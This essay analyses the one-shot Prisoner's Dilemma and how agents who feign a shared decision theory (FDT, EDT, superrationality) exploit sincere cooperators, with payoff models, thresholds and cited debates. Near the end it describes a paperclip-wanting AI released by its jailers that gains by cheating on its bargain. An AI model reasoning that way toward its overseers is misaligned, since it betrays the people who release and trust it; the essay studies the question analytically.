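# Feigning a Shared Decision Theory to Exploit Agents That Cooperate with Their Like

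## Why similar reasoners may cooperate, and what feigning means

Feigning a shared decision theory means pretending to reason like the other player so that they cooperate, and then defecting. A decision theory is a general rule for choosing between acts. Some have the unusual consequence that an agent should cooperate with a stranger it will never meet again, if the stranger reasons in much the same way. An agent that follows such a theory has to judge who reasons like it, and an impostor may try to mislead it.

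### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the game, two players, Ada and Ben, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows Ada's points; Ben's are the same with the roles exchanged.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Ada defects | 3 | 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ada gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore gets her one more point whatever Ben does, so game theorists call it her dominant option. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so both defect and get 1, although both would have preferred the 2 they could have had by cooperating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only his or her own payoffs, and Ada need not form any view of Ben.

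The prisoner's dilemma is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of the two prisoners. Repetition changes the problem because players can punish a defection in the next round. The arguments below concern a game played only once, so this punishment isn't possible.

### Superrationality

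The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter found the case for defecting hard to accept. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he describes writing to twenty friends and asking each for a single letter, C or D, which would count as that person's move against all nineteen others. The payoffs for each pairing were $5, $3, $1 and $0, so each person would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

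Hofstadter hoped that all twenty would cooperate. He argued that if reason alone settles the question, it settles it the same way for everyone, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and since everyone prefers the first outcome, everyone should cooperate. Hofstadter called players who reason this way, and who count on the others to do so too, superrational. He denied that this involved any magic. A pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 revises her opinion of what the other pupils' sealed envelopes contain, without imagining that the figures inside have changed.

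Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector received $43 and each cooperator $15. One defector, Sidney Nagel, said that his choice would not affect anyone else's and that he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. Hofstadter agreed that a player who regards the decisions as independent should defect, but he disputed that they were independent. Even the cooperators did little to encourage him, because their choices were no sign of superrational thinking. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

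A reader commenting on the online essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out a gap in the argument, which is that mutual defection is symmetric too. If similar reasoners choose alike, they cannot reach either of the unequal outcomes, but this alone does not show that they will choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection, which is worse for both. To reach that conclusion, a player has to treat their shared choice as something her own reasoning is still determining. Decision theories disagree about whether she may do this, and the disagreement is easiest to see when the players reason exactly alike.

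### Playing against an exact copy

Suppose Ben is a psychological duplicate of Ada. They sit in separate rooms, and each knows that the other will weigh the same considerations in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use this case in *Functional Decision Theory* to compare three theories.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims at the good "and not just signs of the good". Ada's choice has no effect on what happens in the other room. Let p be the probability she assigns to the copy cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1. Defecting is worth one point more whatever p is, so Ada defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1. A follower of CDT can predict this outcome. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma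 Is a Newcomb Problem*, held that defecting is rational however alike the players are, and however certain they are of deciding alike. He granted that people who cooperate with like-minded partners will probably find that their partners cooperate too, but denied that this gives anyone a reason to cooperate, since the partner would have done the same regardless.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. If Ada learned that she had cooperated, she could infer that her copy had too, and expect 2 points. If she learned that she had defected, she would expect 1, so she cooperates. Her act only has to be evidence about the copy's act; she need not believe that she influences the copy.

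Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever it runs. Ada regards her deliberation as a computation that she and her twin are both running. Both will cooperate if it ends in "cooperate" and defect if it ends in "defect". She prefers the first result, so she cooperates. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises the rule as picking the behaviour that you would want from everything that runs your decision function. It also identifies the controversial step, which is to count logical consequence as a kind of dependence. In a purely physical account of cause and effect, Ada's policy does not affect her twin's.

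EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with an exact copy, but for different reasons, and the difference matters when the other player is not an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with pocket calculators. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, even if their designs differ and they are on opposite sides of the globe, because both compute the same sum. The two calculators may also both be pink, but if the owner of one had bought a green model instead, the other would still be pink. An FDT agent takes the first kind of match, in the answers, into account and ignores the second, in the color.

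The standard example of an irrelevant correlation is an imaginary lesion that makes people fond of smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent, on the usual reading, refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. FDT and CDT agents smoke because refraining would not remove the lesion. Some defenders of EDT have developed versions in which the agent also smokes, so the example does not settle the dispute.

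An exact copy of Ada runs her decision procedure, but FDT lacks a general method for working out which other things in the world depend on that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. When Ada meets a stranger who merely resembles her, she has to estimate how far FDT's principle applies. FDT does not make her cooperate with everyone. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), FDT agents cooperate with their twins and defect against CDT agents, which do not share their decision function.

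### How much correlation is enough

Outside thought experiments, Ada will rarely meet her exact copy. Under EDT, whether she should cooperate then depends on how strongly her choice is evidence about the other agent's choice, and there are two natural ways to measure this.

One is to ask how likely the two players are to make the same choice. Let m be the probability that Ben's choice matches Ada's, and suppose that it is the same whichever way she chooses. If she cooperates, she gets 2 when he matches her and 0 when he does not. If she defects, she gets 1 when he matches her and 3 when he does not. So

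- cooperating yields 2m,
- defecting yields 1m + 3(1 − m), which is 3 − 2m.

Cooperating is better when 2m exceeds 3 − 2m, or when m exceeds 3/4. At m = 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. If the odds of a match are even, as they would be for two coin-tossers, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 2.

The other way is to ask how likely Ben is to follow Ada if she changes her mind. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) build a theory of similar players on this idea. They start from a baseline, which is whatever strategy the players would otherwise follow. When one player considers departing from the baseline, the other makes the same departure with probability b and otherwise keeps to it.

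To see what follows, let q be the probability that Ben cooperates when he is not following Ada. If she cooperates, she gets 2 with probability b. In the remaining cases she can expect 2q. If she defects, she gets 1 with probability b, and in the remaining cases 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. So

- cooperating yields 2b + (1 − b)2q,
- defecting yields b + (1 − b)(1 + 2q).

The terms with q are the same on both lines and cancel, so the advantage of cooperating is 2b − 1, which is positive when b exceeds 1/2. Ada does not need to know what Ben does when he is not following her, which she could seldom find out.

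The threshold of 3/4 applies to the matching probability m, which measures how often two players make the same choice. The threshold of 1/2 applies to the following probability b, which measures how much one player's choice changes with the other's. Saying that two players are "60% similar" leaves open which probability is meant, and whether Ada should cooperate depends on it. If m = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8, so she should defect. If b = 0.6, cooperating is worth 0.2 more than defecting, so she should cooperate.

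In both models, the correlation of choices must exceed one half. This correlation is the probability that Ben cooperates if Ada cooperates, minus the probability that he cooperates if she defects. In the following model it is b. In the matching model it is m − (1 − m), or 2m − 1, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when m exceeds 3/4.

Lewis had in effect reached this result in 1979, in a version of the game where defecting brings a thousand dollars and the partner's cooperation brings a million. He averaged a player's confidence that the partner will cooperate given that she does and her confidence that the partner will defect given that she does. EDT favours cooperating when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. For Lewis's prizes the threshold is 0.5005, barely above chance. In the game between Ada and Ben, defecting brings one point and the partner's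 cooperation brings two, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is again 3/4.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a partner's cooperation were worth 5 points instead of 2, and cooperating still meant giving up 1 point, a correlation above 20% would be enough to justify cooperating.

This report uses the correlation of choices, b, from here on because it is the better measure for studying feigning. A record of matching choices can badly mislead. Suppose Ada has defected in every game against a machine that always defects. Their choices have matched every time, so someone might report that they are 100% similar. But the machine would still have defected if Ada had cooperated, so b is zero and cooperating would have earned her nothing.

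Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that no value of b will sway a CDT agent who regards the correlation as a mere correlation. For an FDT agent, b matters only insofar as Ben's choice depends on the procedure Ada is running, so a correlation like the one in the pink-calculator case would not qualify.

### Professing, resembling and correlating

While preparing their experiments, Kundu and colleagues first told AI models only that they were some percentage similar to their opponent. Some models took this to mean a vague likeness of style or values, some the chance that the two answers were correlated, and some the chance that both players drew their answers from the same distribution. These readings call for different decisions, so the researchers rewrote the instruction. Arguments about feigning involve a related confusion between professing the same decision theory, having a similar decision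 procedure and making correlated choices.

Professing a decision theory means saying, or otherwise indicating, that one follows it. This is easy to do, and even a sincere claim can be false. One commenter on *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes people who have read about FDT, admire it and announce that they will now cooperate, but who can't model the other player well enough for their choice to depend on that player's reasoning. The commenter thinks such people may be closer to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it than to an FDT agent.

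Two agents have similar decision procedures if they arrive at their choices in similar ways, and a shared label is weak evidence of that. Another commenter on the essay notes that two agents may both be rational yet pursue different goals and run quite different algorithms, since rationality limits what an agent may choose but doesn't determine how it chooses. The same is true of agents that follow FDT, a principle that many different minds could try to apply with different beliefs about each other.

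Correlation between choices is a relation between two acts in a particular game. Similar decision procedures often produce it, but not always. Lewis mentions two people who are alike in that both tend to choose at random, so neither can infer anything from their likeness about what the other will do. Dissimilar agents can also make correlated choices. A good predictor who studies Ada and copies her expected move will reliably match her choice, whatever procedure the predictor uses for their own decisions.

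The calculation that gave the threshold of one half depends only on the correlation, so Ben's claim to follow FDT matters to Ada only insofar as it raises her estimate of b. That inference can fail in two ways. Ben may not reason as he says he does, or his reasoning may not lead to the choice Ada expects in this game. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent published by MIRI, describes cooperation only between two agents who *know* that they are both following FDT. Whether agents who merely profess to follow FDT have grounds to trust one another is a separate question.

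### Cues, sincere cooperators and feigners

Ada cannot observe b, so she has to rely on something she can observe. A similarity cue is anything observable that one agent takes as a sign that another reasons as it does. It can be a statement, a label, a pattern of past behaviour, a score or a piece of code. A sincere cooperator displays the cue and cooperates with others that display it, while a feigner displays the cue to get others to cooperate, but defects.

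Two strangers, Ada and Ben, are about to play a single round for the points in the table. Each says, "I follow functional decision theory, and I cooperate with others who do." If both are sincere, each gets 2. If Ben is feigning, he gets 3 and Ada gets 0. Ben says the same thing in both cases, and Ada has to choose before she learns whether he is sincere.

The definition depends on what Ben displays, why he displays it and what he does, not on which theory he really holds. The obvious feigner is a follower of CDT who has learned the right phrases, but Ben might also be telling the truth when he says he follows FDT. If he concludes that Ada will cooperate with anyone who utters the sentence, then her move depends on his statement and not on his decision procedure, so FDT gives him no reason to cooperate. He is still a feigner if he spoke in order to get her cooperation. An open defector, who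 doesn't pretend to reason like Ada, is not a feigner. Neither is someone who announces FDT in good faith and then defects out of nerves, because he didn't choose his words for their effect on Ada, even though she loses the same 2 points.

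## The case that feigning pays

Critics of superrational cooperation think that Ben's extra point is no accident of the example. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Agents that cooperate with their like have to go by a cue. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes the view that one should cooperate with "a sufficiently similar opponent", but Ada cannot see similarity itself.
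2. An agent can display the cue without having the disposition behind it.
3. If Ada responds only to the cue, then once Ben has displayed it his choice makes no difference to hers. He gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so he defects.
4. Every cue that is cheap to display therefore attracts feigners, who take points from the agents that honour it.

CDT, EDT and FDT agree on the third step. They disagree about cases in which the two choices are linked, and here the choices are not linked.

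### How critics have put it

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s, as LaVictoire (2014) recounts, that two agents with mutual knowledge of each other's rationality should be able to cooperate. This doesn't explain how they would get that knowledge. On Wikipedia's talk page *Talk:Superrationality*, a contributor signing as "Mr. Runtime error" raises this problem. He grants that Hofstadter is right if a player somehow just knows that his opponent is superrational, but calls that a trivial variant of the game. A player who has to infer it from signs of logical thinking could be wrong. The contributor imagines defecting against a superrational opponent after seeming logical in every earlier situation, and he doubts that this one act would reveal a flaw so deep that the opponent could have noticed it beforehand.

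A longer version comes from an exchange on the forum LessWrong about timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives TDT much the same rule as FDT's. One participant claimed that a TDT agent would cooperate with a stranger if it thought the stranger was probably a TDT agent with the same expectation about it. Another replied that TDT, if it amounts to superrationality, is "vulnerable to free riders". A player who confidently expects to meet TDT agents gives everyone else a reason not to be one, because they can defect against her and collect 3. She should foresee this, lower her estimate and defect. Her defecting gives the others no reason to start cooperating, so play settles at mutual defection, the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

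The same critic granted that Ada can safely cooperate if she is highly confident that she faces a mental clone, which is a stronger condition than sharing a decision theory. But even a large population of clones would be at risk if they played anonymously. Once a defector appeared, by random mutation or by design, it would exploit the clones until they revised their beliefs and defected too. It would not have to speak, because the clones treat membership of the population as the sign that a player is a clone.

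A commenter on *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* warns against cooperating with anyone who claims to follow FDT, because someone can falsely make that claim, win unconditional cooperation and then defect. According to the commenter, "any decision theory (or just common sense)" recommends defecting against a player who will cooperate regardless.

Steve, another critic of the essay, proposed copying the source code of a rational agent written by Isaac, the essayist, and adding one instruction, to defect against Isaac's agent in a prisoner's dilemma. The two programs would act alike in every other situation, so no record of past behaviour would distinguish them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copy would get the highest payoff and the original the lowest. Isaac answered that he was assuming the players could read each other's code, so his agent would see the extra instruction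 and defect too. Steve replied that reading an opponent's code and resembling the opponent are different grounds for cooperating.

### What a feigner gains

Suppose many agents display the same cue and meet in random pairs for a single round. A share s of them are sincere cooperators and the rest are feigners. The sincere ones can't tell which agents are feigning, so they cooperate with everyone in the group.

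A sincere cooperator gets 2 when her partner is sincere and 0 when he is feigning. A feigner gets 3 from a sincere partner and 1 from another feigner. On average, then,

- a sincere cooperator earns 2s,
- a feigner earns 3s + (1 − s), which is 1 + 2s.

| Sincere share s | Sincere cooperator earns | Feigner earns | Average over the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
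| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The feigner is one point ahead at every value of s, because defecting earns one point more than cooperating against any partner. But feigning lowers the group's total score. In a large group, a sincere cooperator who turns feigner gains one point, while the other members lose two points in total.

Feigning also beats defecting openly. If the others know that Ben is a defector, they defect against him and he gets 1. If he shows the cue, he gets 1 + 2s, which is more than 1 as long as any sincere cooperators remain.

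Everybody gets 1 point when nobody cooperates. Ada earns more than that by honouring the cue only if s is above 1/2. At s = 0.3 she earns 0.6, so she and the other sincere cooperators would be better off if they all ignored the cue.

Her own reason for cooperating leads to the same threshold. Suppose that the sincere partners reason so much like Ada that they will choose whatever she does, while feigners always defect. The correlation between her choice and a random partner's is then s. She can expect 2s if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, since the sincere partners would then defect too. Followers of EDT should therefore cooperate with partners who show the cue while s exceeds 1/2 and stop when it falls below, as should followers of FDT who believe that the sincere partners are running the same decision procedure as they are.

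On these assumptions, Ben's higher payoff from feigning gives Ada no reason to copy him. An agent can earn 1 + 2s only if the sincere partners keep cooperating when it defects. They do so when Ben defects but not when Ada does, so she can earn only 2s or 1.

Isaac accepted the warning about people who merely claim to follow FDT. He replied that a player should cooperate only if more than 75% confident that the other player will make the same decision. This figure assumes that a match is equally likely whichever choice Ada makes. But a feigner matches her whenever she defects and never when she cooperates, so cooperating is worthwhile for her if just over half of those who claim to follow FDT are sincere.

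Higher stakes let the practice survive more feigners, but they don't remove the temptation to feign. If a partner's cooperation were worth 5 points instead of 2, a sincere cooperator would earn 5s and a feigner 1 + 5s. Ada could keep cooperating even if almost four in five displayers were feigners, but each feigner would still earn one point more than she did.

### When the practice unravels

The drop in the sincere share depends on the number of potential feigners. For example, a population of 100 agents might contain 30 sincere cooperators and 70 open defectors. At first only the sincere cooperators use the cue. When two of them meet, each gets 2, and in every other meeting both players get 1. With random pairing, the sincere cooperators earn about 1.3 on average and the defectors earn 1.

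Then the 70 learn the right phrase. The sincere share of those using it drops from 100% to 30%, so the sincere cooperators earn 0.6 and the feigners 1.6. Once the sincere cooperators notice that the phrase no longer distinguishes them from feigners, they stop cooperating with those who use it, and everyone gets 1. The feigners' gain is therefore temporary, but it leaves the 30 unable to identify one another.

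With 70 sincere cooperators and 30 defectors, however, s is still 0.7 even if all 30 defectors adopt the phrase. The sincere cooperators then earn 1.4, which is less than the 1.7 they earned when defectors were easy to recognise but more than they would earn if everyone defected, so they have no reason to stop cooperating.

The LessWrong critic overlooks this case. The critic argues that because free riders have an incentive to feign, Ada should lower her estimate and defect. But lowering her estimate from 0.9 to 0.7 does not justify defecting. It has to fall below one half, and if there are too few opportunists to lower it that far, some of the sincere cooperators must defect too.

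Feigning might spread because agents imitate whoever is earning most, or because the most successful types leave the most successors. Either process depends on the feigner's steady one-point lead, and evolutionary models of imitators make it precise. The critic had in mind a different route, in which sincere cooperators work out that feigning pays and become feigners. This route is less secure, because an agent that was sincere for the reasons TDT gives would have to ask what other agents like it will conclude from the same reasoning.

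### The assumptions behind the one-point lead

The calculation assumes that displaying the cue does not lower the feigner's payoff, that nobody detects feigners, that the players never meet again, and that one agent's decision to feign does not change anyone else's behaviour. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

Deducting the same number of points from everyone who gives the cue does not help. If the deduction is c, a feigner nets 1 + 2s − c and a sincere cooperator nets 2s − c. Feigning still beats open defection while c is less than 2s. Any deduction large enough to deter feigners would leave the sincere cooperator with less than zero, when she could have had 1 from general defection. To cancel the feigner's lead, he has to lose at least one point more than she does for giving the cue.

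Detection is more effective. Suppose that sincere cooperators recognise a feigner with probability d before they choose, defect when they do, and never mistake one another for feigners. If s is the share of sincere cooperators, a feigner then earns 1 + 2s(1 − d). A sincere cooperator earns 2s + d(1 − s), since she gets 1 rather than 0 from each feigner she catches. At s = 0.9, sincere cooperators earn more than feigners if they catch more than about 53% of them. The question on Wikipedia's talk page was in effect whether they have any chance of recognising a feigner who has behaved logically until now.

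Further rounds with the same partner weaken the case for feigning too. Suppose Ada and Ben play three rounds, and she defects in every round after his first defection. Defecting from the start earns him 3 + 1 + 1, or 5 points, while steady cooperation earns him 6. He can still get 7 by cooperating twice and defecting in the last round. Repetition therefore deters early betrayal better than late betrayal, at least when players know which round is last.

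The remaining assumption, about influence on others, matters most to the dispute between decision theories. A lone feigner in a large population barely changes s, so he bears almost none of the damage he does. Now suppose that a share k of those displaying the cue are currently sincere but will do whatever Ada does, because they are weighing the same question in the same way. If she stays sincere, so do they, and she earns 2s. If she feigns, so do they, the sincere share falls to s − k, and she earns 1 + 2(s − k). Feigning is better for her only if k is below 1/2. At s = 0.9 and k = 0.6, she earns 1.8 by staying sincere and 1.6 by feigning. If k is only 0.2, feigning earns her 2.4.

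The threshold for k is the same as the threshold for the correlation of choices, but applied to the decision to become a feigner. If Ada followed CDT, she would ignore k, because her decision does not cause the others'. A programmer like Steve, who decides from outside whether to add one line to a copied agent, may have a k close to zero. The case for feigning is therefore stronger for outsiders who do not reason like the sincere cooperators than for the sincere cooperators.

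### Exploits that need no pretence

Some free riders can benefit without feigning anything. In a three-player version of the game, everyone starts with 1 point, and each cooperator gives up 1 point to give each of the others 2. Ada and her exact copy play with Cal, who openly defects. If Ada and her copy cooperate, they get 2 points each and Cal gets 5. If they defect, all three get 1. Ada and her copy therefore do better by cooperating, even though they know that Cal is taking advantage of them.

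*Decision Theory Paradox*, a LessWrong post about three-player dilemmas, shows how such tolerance can put agents at a disadvantage. It introduces CliqueBots, programs that cooperate only if both other players are CliqueBots. In a population that starts with any mix of CliqueBots, TDT agents and unconditional defectors, the other two types become vanishingly rare relative to CliqueBots. The reason may be the one illustrated by Cal's game, where an agent that withholds cooperation gains whenever the other two players cooperate.

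Other exploits depend on knowing which decision theory an agent follows. The blogger omnizoid, who had called FDT crazy, invited opponents to debate him in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*. One participant said that FDT agents are exploitable because they have in effect committed themselves to FDT rather than to their own goals, so an adversary can contrive situations in which following FDT works against those goals. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives several examples, including a government that tortures everyone who thinks FDT is right. Another example reverses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a box only for people it expects to leave a smaller sum untouched. In the reversed version, a predictor gives a million dollars to people who would take both sums in Newcomb's problem and nothing to those who would take only the box.

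The essay grants that such cases may seem unfair, but argues that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, since it also ties the money to how people decide. The cases do show that no decision theory is best in every conceivable environment. They are a weaker objection to FDT in particular, because anyone can also imagine a government that tortures followers of CDT.

The participant's other exploit was blackmail. FDT's usual protection against blackmail is a reputation for refusing. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, discusses a blackmailer who has only a one in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) chance of picking someone who would refuse. Giving in costs $1 and refusing costs $1,000,000. Heighn argues that it is still better to be someone who refuses, since such a person will almost certainly never be threatened. Someone known to pay is likely to be threatened. In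 *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a man who would lose more by exposing his blackmailer than by paying her. She blackmails him because she knows this, and he would be better off if people thought him irrational enough to refuse. So an agent known to follow ordinary self-interest can also invite exploitation.

A reputation for refusing deters only blackmailers who want to be paid. The participant in the thread proposed to adopt a new goal, making functional decision theorists look stupid, and then to blackmail them. He would succeed whether they paid or refused and suffered for it. Others objected that changing his goals to extract payment is a threat by proxy, which FDT agents ignore, so he has no reason to change them. He answered that he would do it anyway, and had done it to a self-described FDT agent. One critic conceded that if the hostility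 is genuine, an FDT agent might well pay, just as it might pay someone who sincerely enjoys turning metal into paperclips to leave the metal alone. The critic added that one could construct such an enemy for any decision theory.

The blackmailer said he was punishing the decision to use FDT, whatever strategy FDT then recommended. The critic questioned what counts as using FDT, giving the example of a program that runs FDT if "true" is true and CDT otherwise. This program always does what FDT recommends, but it has not simply replaced itself with FDT, so the blackmailer would have to decide whether it deserves punishment. The blackmailer himself advised potential victims not to commit to a decision theory in a way that others can read.

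A feigner copies Ada's announcement that she follows FDT to pass for one of her kind. Ada can defend herself without giving up FDT by demanding better evidence before she cooperates. A blackmailer of this sort uses the announcement to identify her as a target. No change in how she plays will satisfy him while she still follows FDT, so her best protection is to keep her decision theory secret. But then sincere cooperators can't recognise her either.

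## The reply that a shared philosophy is no reason to cooperate

Defenders of superrational cooperation can answer that Ada's reasoning would be mistaken even if Ben were sincere. She cooperates because he says he follows FDT and she follows it too, but neither EDT nor FDT recommends cooperating with someone just because they hold the same theory. EDT recommends it when Ada's choice is strong enough evidence about Ben's, and FDT when his choice depends on the procedure she is running. Ben can say he follows FDT, and even believe in it, without any such link between their choices, so on this view feigners exploit only agents who misapply their own theory.

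People do make this mistake. In *49* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP about programs that read each other's code before playing, the host Daniel Filan recalls a prisoner's dilemma tournament between such programs. Many entrants wrote programs that cooperated if they found a string of characters meaning "I will cooperate with you" in the other program's code. A program can contain that string and still defect, and Filan remarks that the approach doesn't quite make sense if you think hard about it.

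### Cooperation without goodwill

One defender of FDT has complained that people who learn about such theories come to think of agents who follow them as friendly to one another. The defender's counterexample is a version of Newcomb's problem without a prediction. Someone puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another, and lets an FDT agent take either or both. The agent takes both, because it would leave the thousand only if getting the million depended on that.

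FDT agents treat the prisoner's dilemma in the same way. Against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, Ada gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so she defects. She would cooperate with it only if other players' choices depended on how she treats rocks. Suppose 10% of her opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate with her only if she would cooperate with both them and a rock. She gets 2 each time if she cooperates with everyone, but if she defects against rocks, she gets 3 from each rock and at most 1 from each of the others, for an average of at most 1.2. She therefore cooperates with rocks, but still to get more points for herself.

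The defender was arguing against the hope that a powerful AI following such a theory would leave humanity a share of the universe. Suppose people have locked up an AI that wants only paperclips and are willing to release it in return for half the universe. They inspect it, find that it looks like the right kind of agent, and estimate a 50% chance that it will keep the bargain. That gives them a quarter of the universe in expectation, so they release it. But they would have released it even if it was going to cheat, and cheating gets it twice as many paperclips.

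The jailers are mistaken even if 50% is an accurate estimate for AIs of this type. An individual AI still has no reason to keep the bargain, because its own conduct makes no difference to its release. Likewise, if Ben would cooperate whatever Ada did, she has no reason to cooperate herself, even if she is 90% sure that he will.

### Similar procedures rather than common rationality

Oesterheld distinguishes two versions of Hofstadter's experiment. In both, twenty people choose without communicating. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the other nineteen $2, and anyone who defects keeps $5, so each person gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. In one version the organiser tells the participants that he chose them for their rationality, and in the other that they think in similar ways about odd decision problems like this one.

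Oesterheld generally prefers to argue from the similarity of agents' decision algorithms. He considers such arguments more rigorous, and more widely applicable when no authority vouches for everyone's rationality. Rational people can disagree about what rationality requires in this game, as Hofstadter's friends did. If they think alike about it, they will probably reach the same answer, whatever they call their method.

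The required link can be weak when one choice benefits many people. If three of the other nineteen would do whatever Ada does, and her choice is no evidence of what the remaining sixteen will do, cooperating costs her $5 and brings her $6. She therefore gains by cooperating even if those sixteen are all feigners, as long as she really is linked to the other three.

But the organiser vouches for the similarity in the version with similar thinkers, too. Without him, each participant has to judge it from what the others say and do, and a shared interest in superrationality is the most obvious evidence. One reader complained that even Oesterheld often treats "all superrationalists" and "agents whose algorithms resemble mine" as the same group.

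Buhler has tried to set out what is required for Ada's choice to be linked to Ben's. They need compatible decision theories, they must draw similar conclusions from similar evidence, and they must have seen compatible evidence. If Ada believes all this is likely enough, and she accepts superrationality, she should cooperate.

In one of Buhler's examples, John and Arif both follow EDT, but only John believes their choices are linked. John therefore cooperates and Arif defects. John gets 0 and Arif gets 3, although neither has lied and both have applied EDT correctly to their beliefs.

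A critic questioned whether it matters how the players form their beliefs. If Alice and Bob use the same decision rule and hold the same beliefs, including the belief that they are alike, both will cooperate, even if they formed those beliefs in different ways. Buhler replied that believing in a link does not create one. Alice might believe she is linked to a program that always cooperates. Both would then cooperate, but the program would have cooperated even if she had defected, and defecting would have earned her 3 instead of 2.

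The critic is right about what Alice should do given her beliefs, but as Buhler points out, those beliefs may be false. The reply to feigning therefore has a weakness, because an agent can apply EDT correctly and still lose to a feigner who has misled her about the link between their choices.

### How sure Ada needs to be

Buhler's *Appendix* calculates what an agent should do when unsure whether the link exists, treating the link as all or nothing. Let α be the probability Ada assigns to the link existing, and let q be the probability that Ben cooperates if the link does not exist.

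In her game with Ben, Ada should cooperate when α is above 1/2. The threshold is the same for the correlation of choices, because being unsure of a complete link affects her calculation in the same way as being sure of a partial one.

The probability q drops out only because Ben's move does not affect how much Ada gains by defecting. Buhler also considers a game that pays 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In that game an unlinked Ada gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector. The condition becomes

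- α > (1 + q) / (3 + q).

The threshold is 1/3 if every unlinked stranger would defect (q = 0) and 1/2 if every unlinked stranger would cooperate (q = 1). So at a given α, Ada has more reason to cooperate when the unlinked strangers are feigners than when they cooperate with everyone, because she gives up less by not defecting against feigners.

If Buhler is right about the conditions, Ada needs to know much more than Ben's decision theory to estimate α. Suppose she is certain that he follows EDT. She thinks it 70% likely that he forms beliefs as she does and, if he does, 70% likely that he has seen compatible evidence. Then α is 0.49, and she should defect in the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

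In the case for feigning, she could cooperate whenever more than half of those displaying the cue were sincere, but only on the assumption that every sincere partner would choose as she did. If 80% are sincere and only 60% of those are linked to her, α is 0.48. That is below one half, so she should defect, even though all the sincere partners would have cooperated with her in good faith.

### A superrationalist who would defect

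Two people who accepted superrationality argued about this on the Effective Altruism Forum. One thought that only a very small subset of superrationalists had decision procedures similar enough to their own. When this person asked whether the other would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with anyone who accepts superrationality, the other said yes.

The questioner then said that they fully accepted superrationality but would still defect and exploit this, and asked why that didn't prove that a shared belief in superrationality was insufficient.

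The respondent first clarified that a "superrational cooperator" must both know about superrationality and want the gains from trading on it. People with very local or easily satisfied goals might understand the idea but have no use for it. The respondent expected those who did want the gains to work out what everyone else wanted and aim at the same compromise, so their reasoning would make their actions correlated.

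This clarification makes the claim easier to defend but less useful to Ada. If belonging to the group requires wanting to cooperate, its members can trust one another. But Ada can't tell from Ben's endorsement of superrationality whether he belongs, since the questioner endorsed it too.

The other point was that a deceiver's decision to defect is evidence that there is less trust for him to exploit. To succeed, he has to defect while many others expect agents like him to cooperate. But his own behaviour is evidence about how agents like him behave, and so about what others will predict. If he decides to defect, he should expect more agents like him to defect and others to trust such agents less.

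The respondent accepted that some agents might be trusted and still defect, but held that they could not bring this about deliberately. The respondent also expected trust to fall short of certainty. Agents gain the most from defecting when nearly everyone else in their group cooperates, so cooperation rates above about 99% should be rare. Someone who wants the gains from cooperation would do best to cooperate in a simple and obvious way, since even a reputation for trying to be clever would do too much harm.

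### Correlation, reciprocity and players who look alike

The deceiver's-evidence argument conflates two ways Ben's choice might be connected with Ada's. An analysis of one-shot cooperation separates them with a story in which two civilisations glimpse each other once through a wormhole and each picks one person to play. A player who cooperates runs a 1% risk of death, while a player who defects exposes the other to a 2% risk. As in Ada and Ben's game, each player gains twice as much from a partner's cooperation as they lose by cooperating.

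The players' decisions may be correlated directly, because similar minds are facing the same question, or through prediction. If Ada cooperates only with people she predicts will cooperate with her, and she predicts well, Ben's decision is correlated with her prediction and so with her move. The analysis calls this reciprocity. It can work between very different players, as long as they understand each other.

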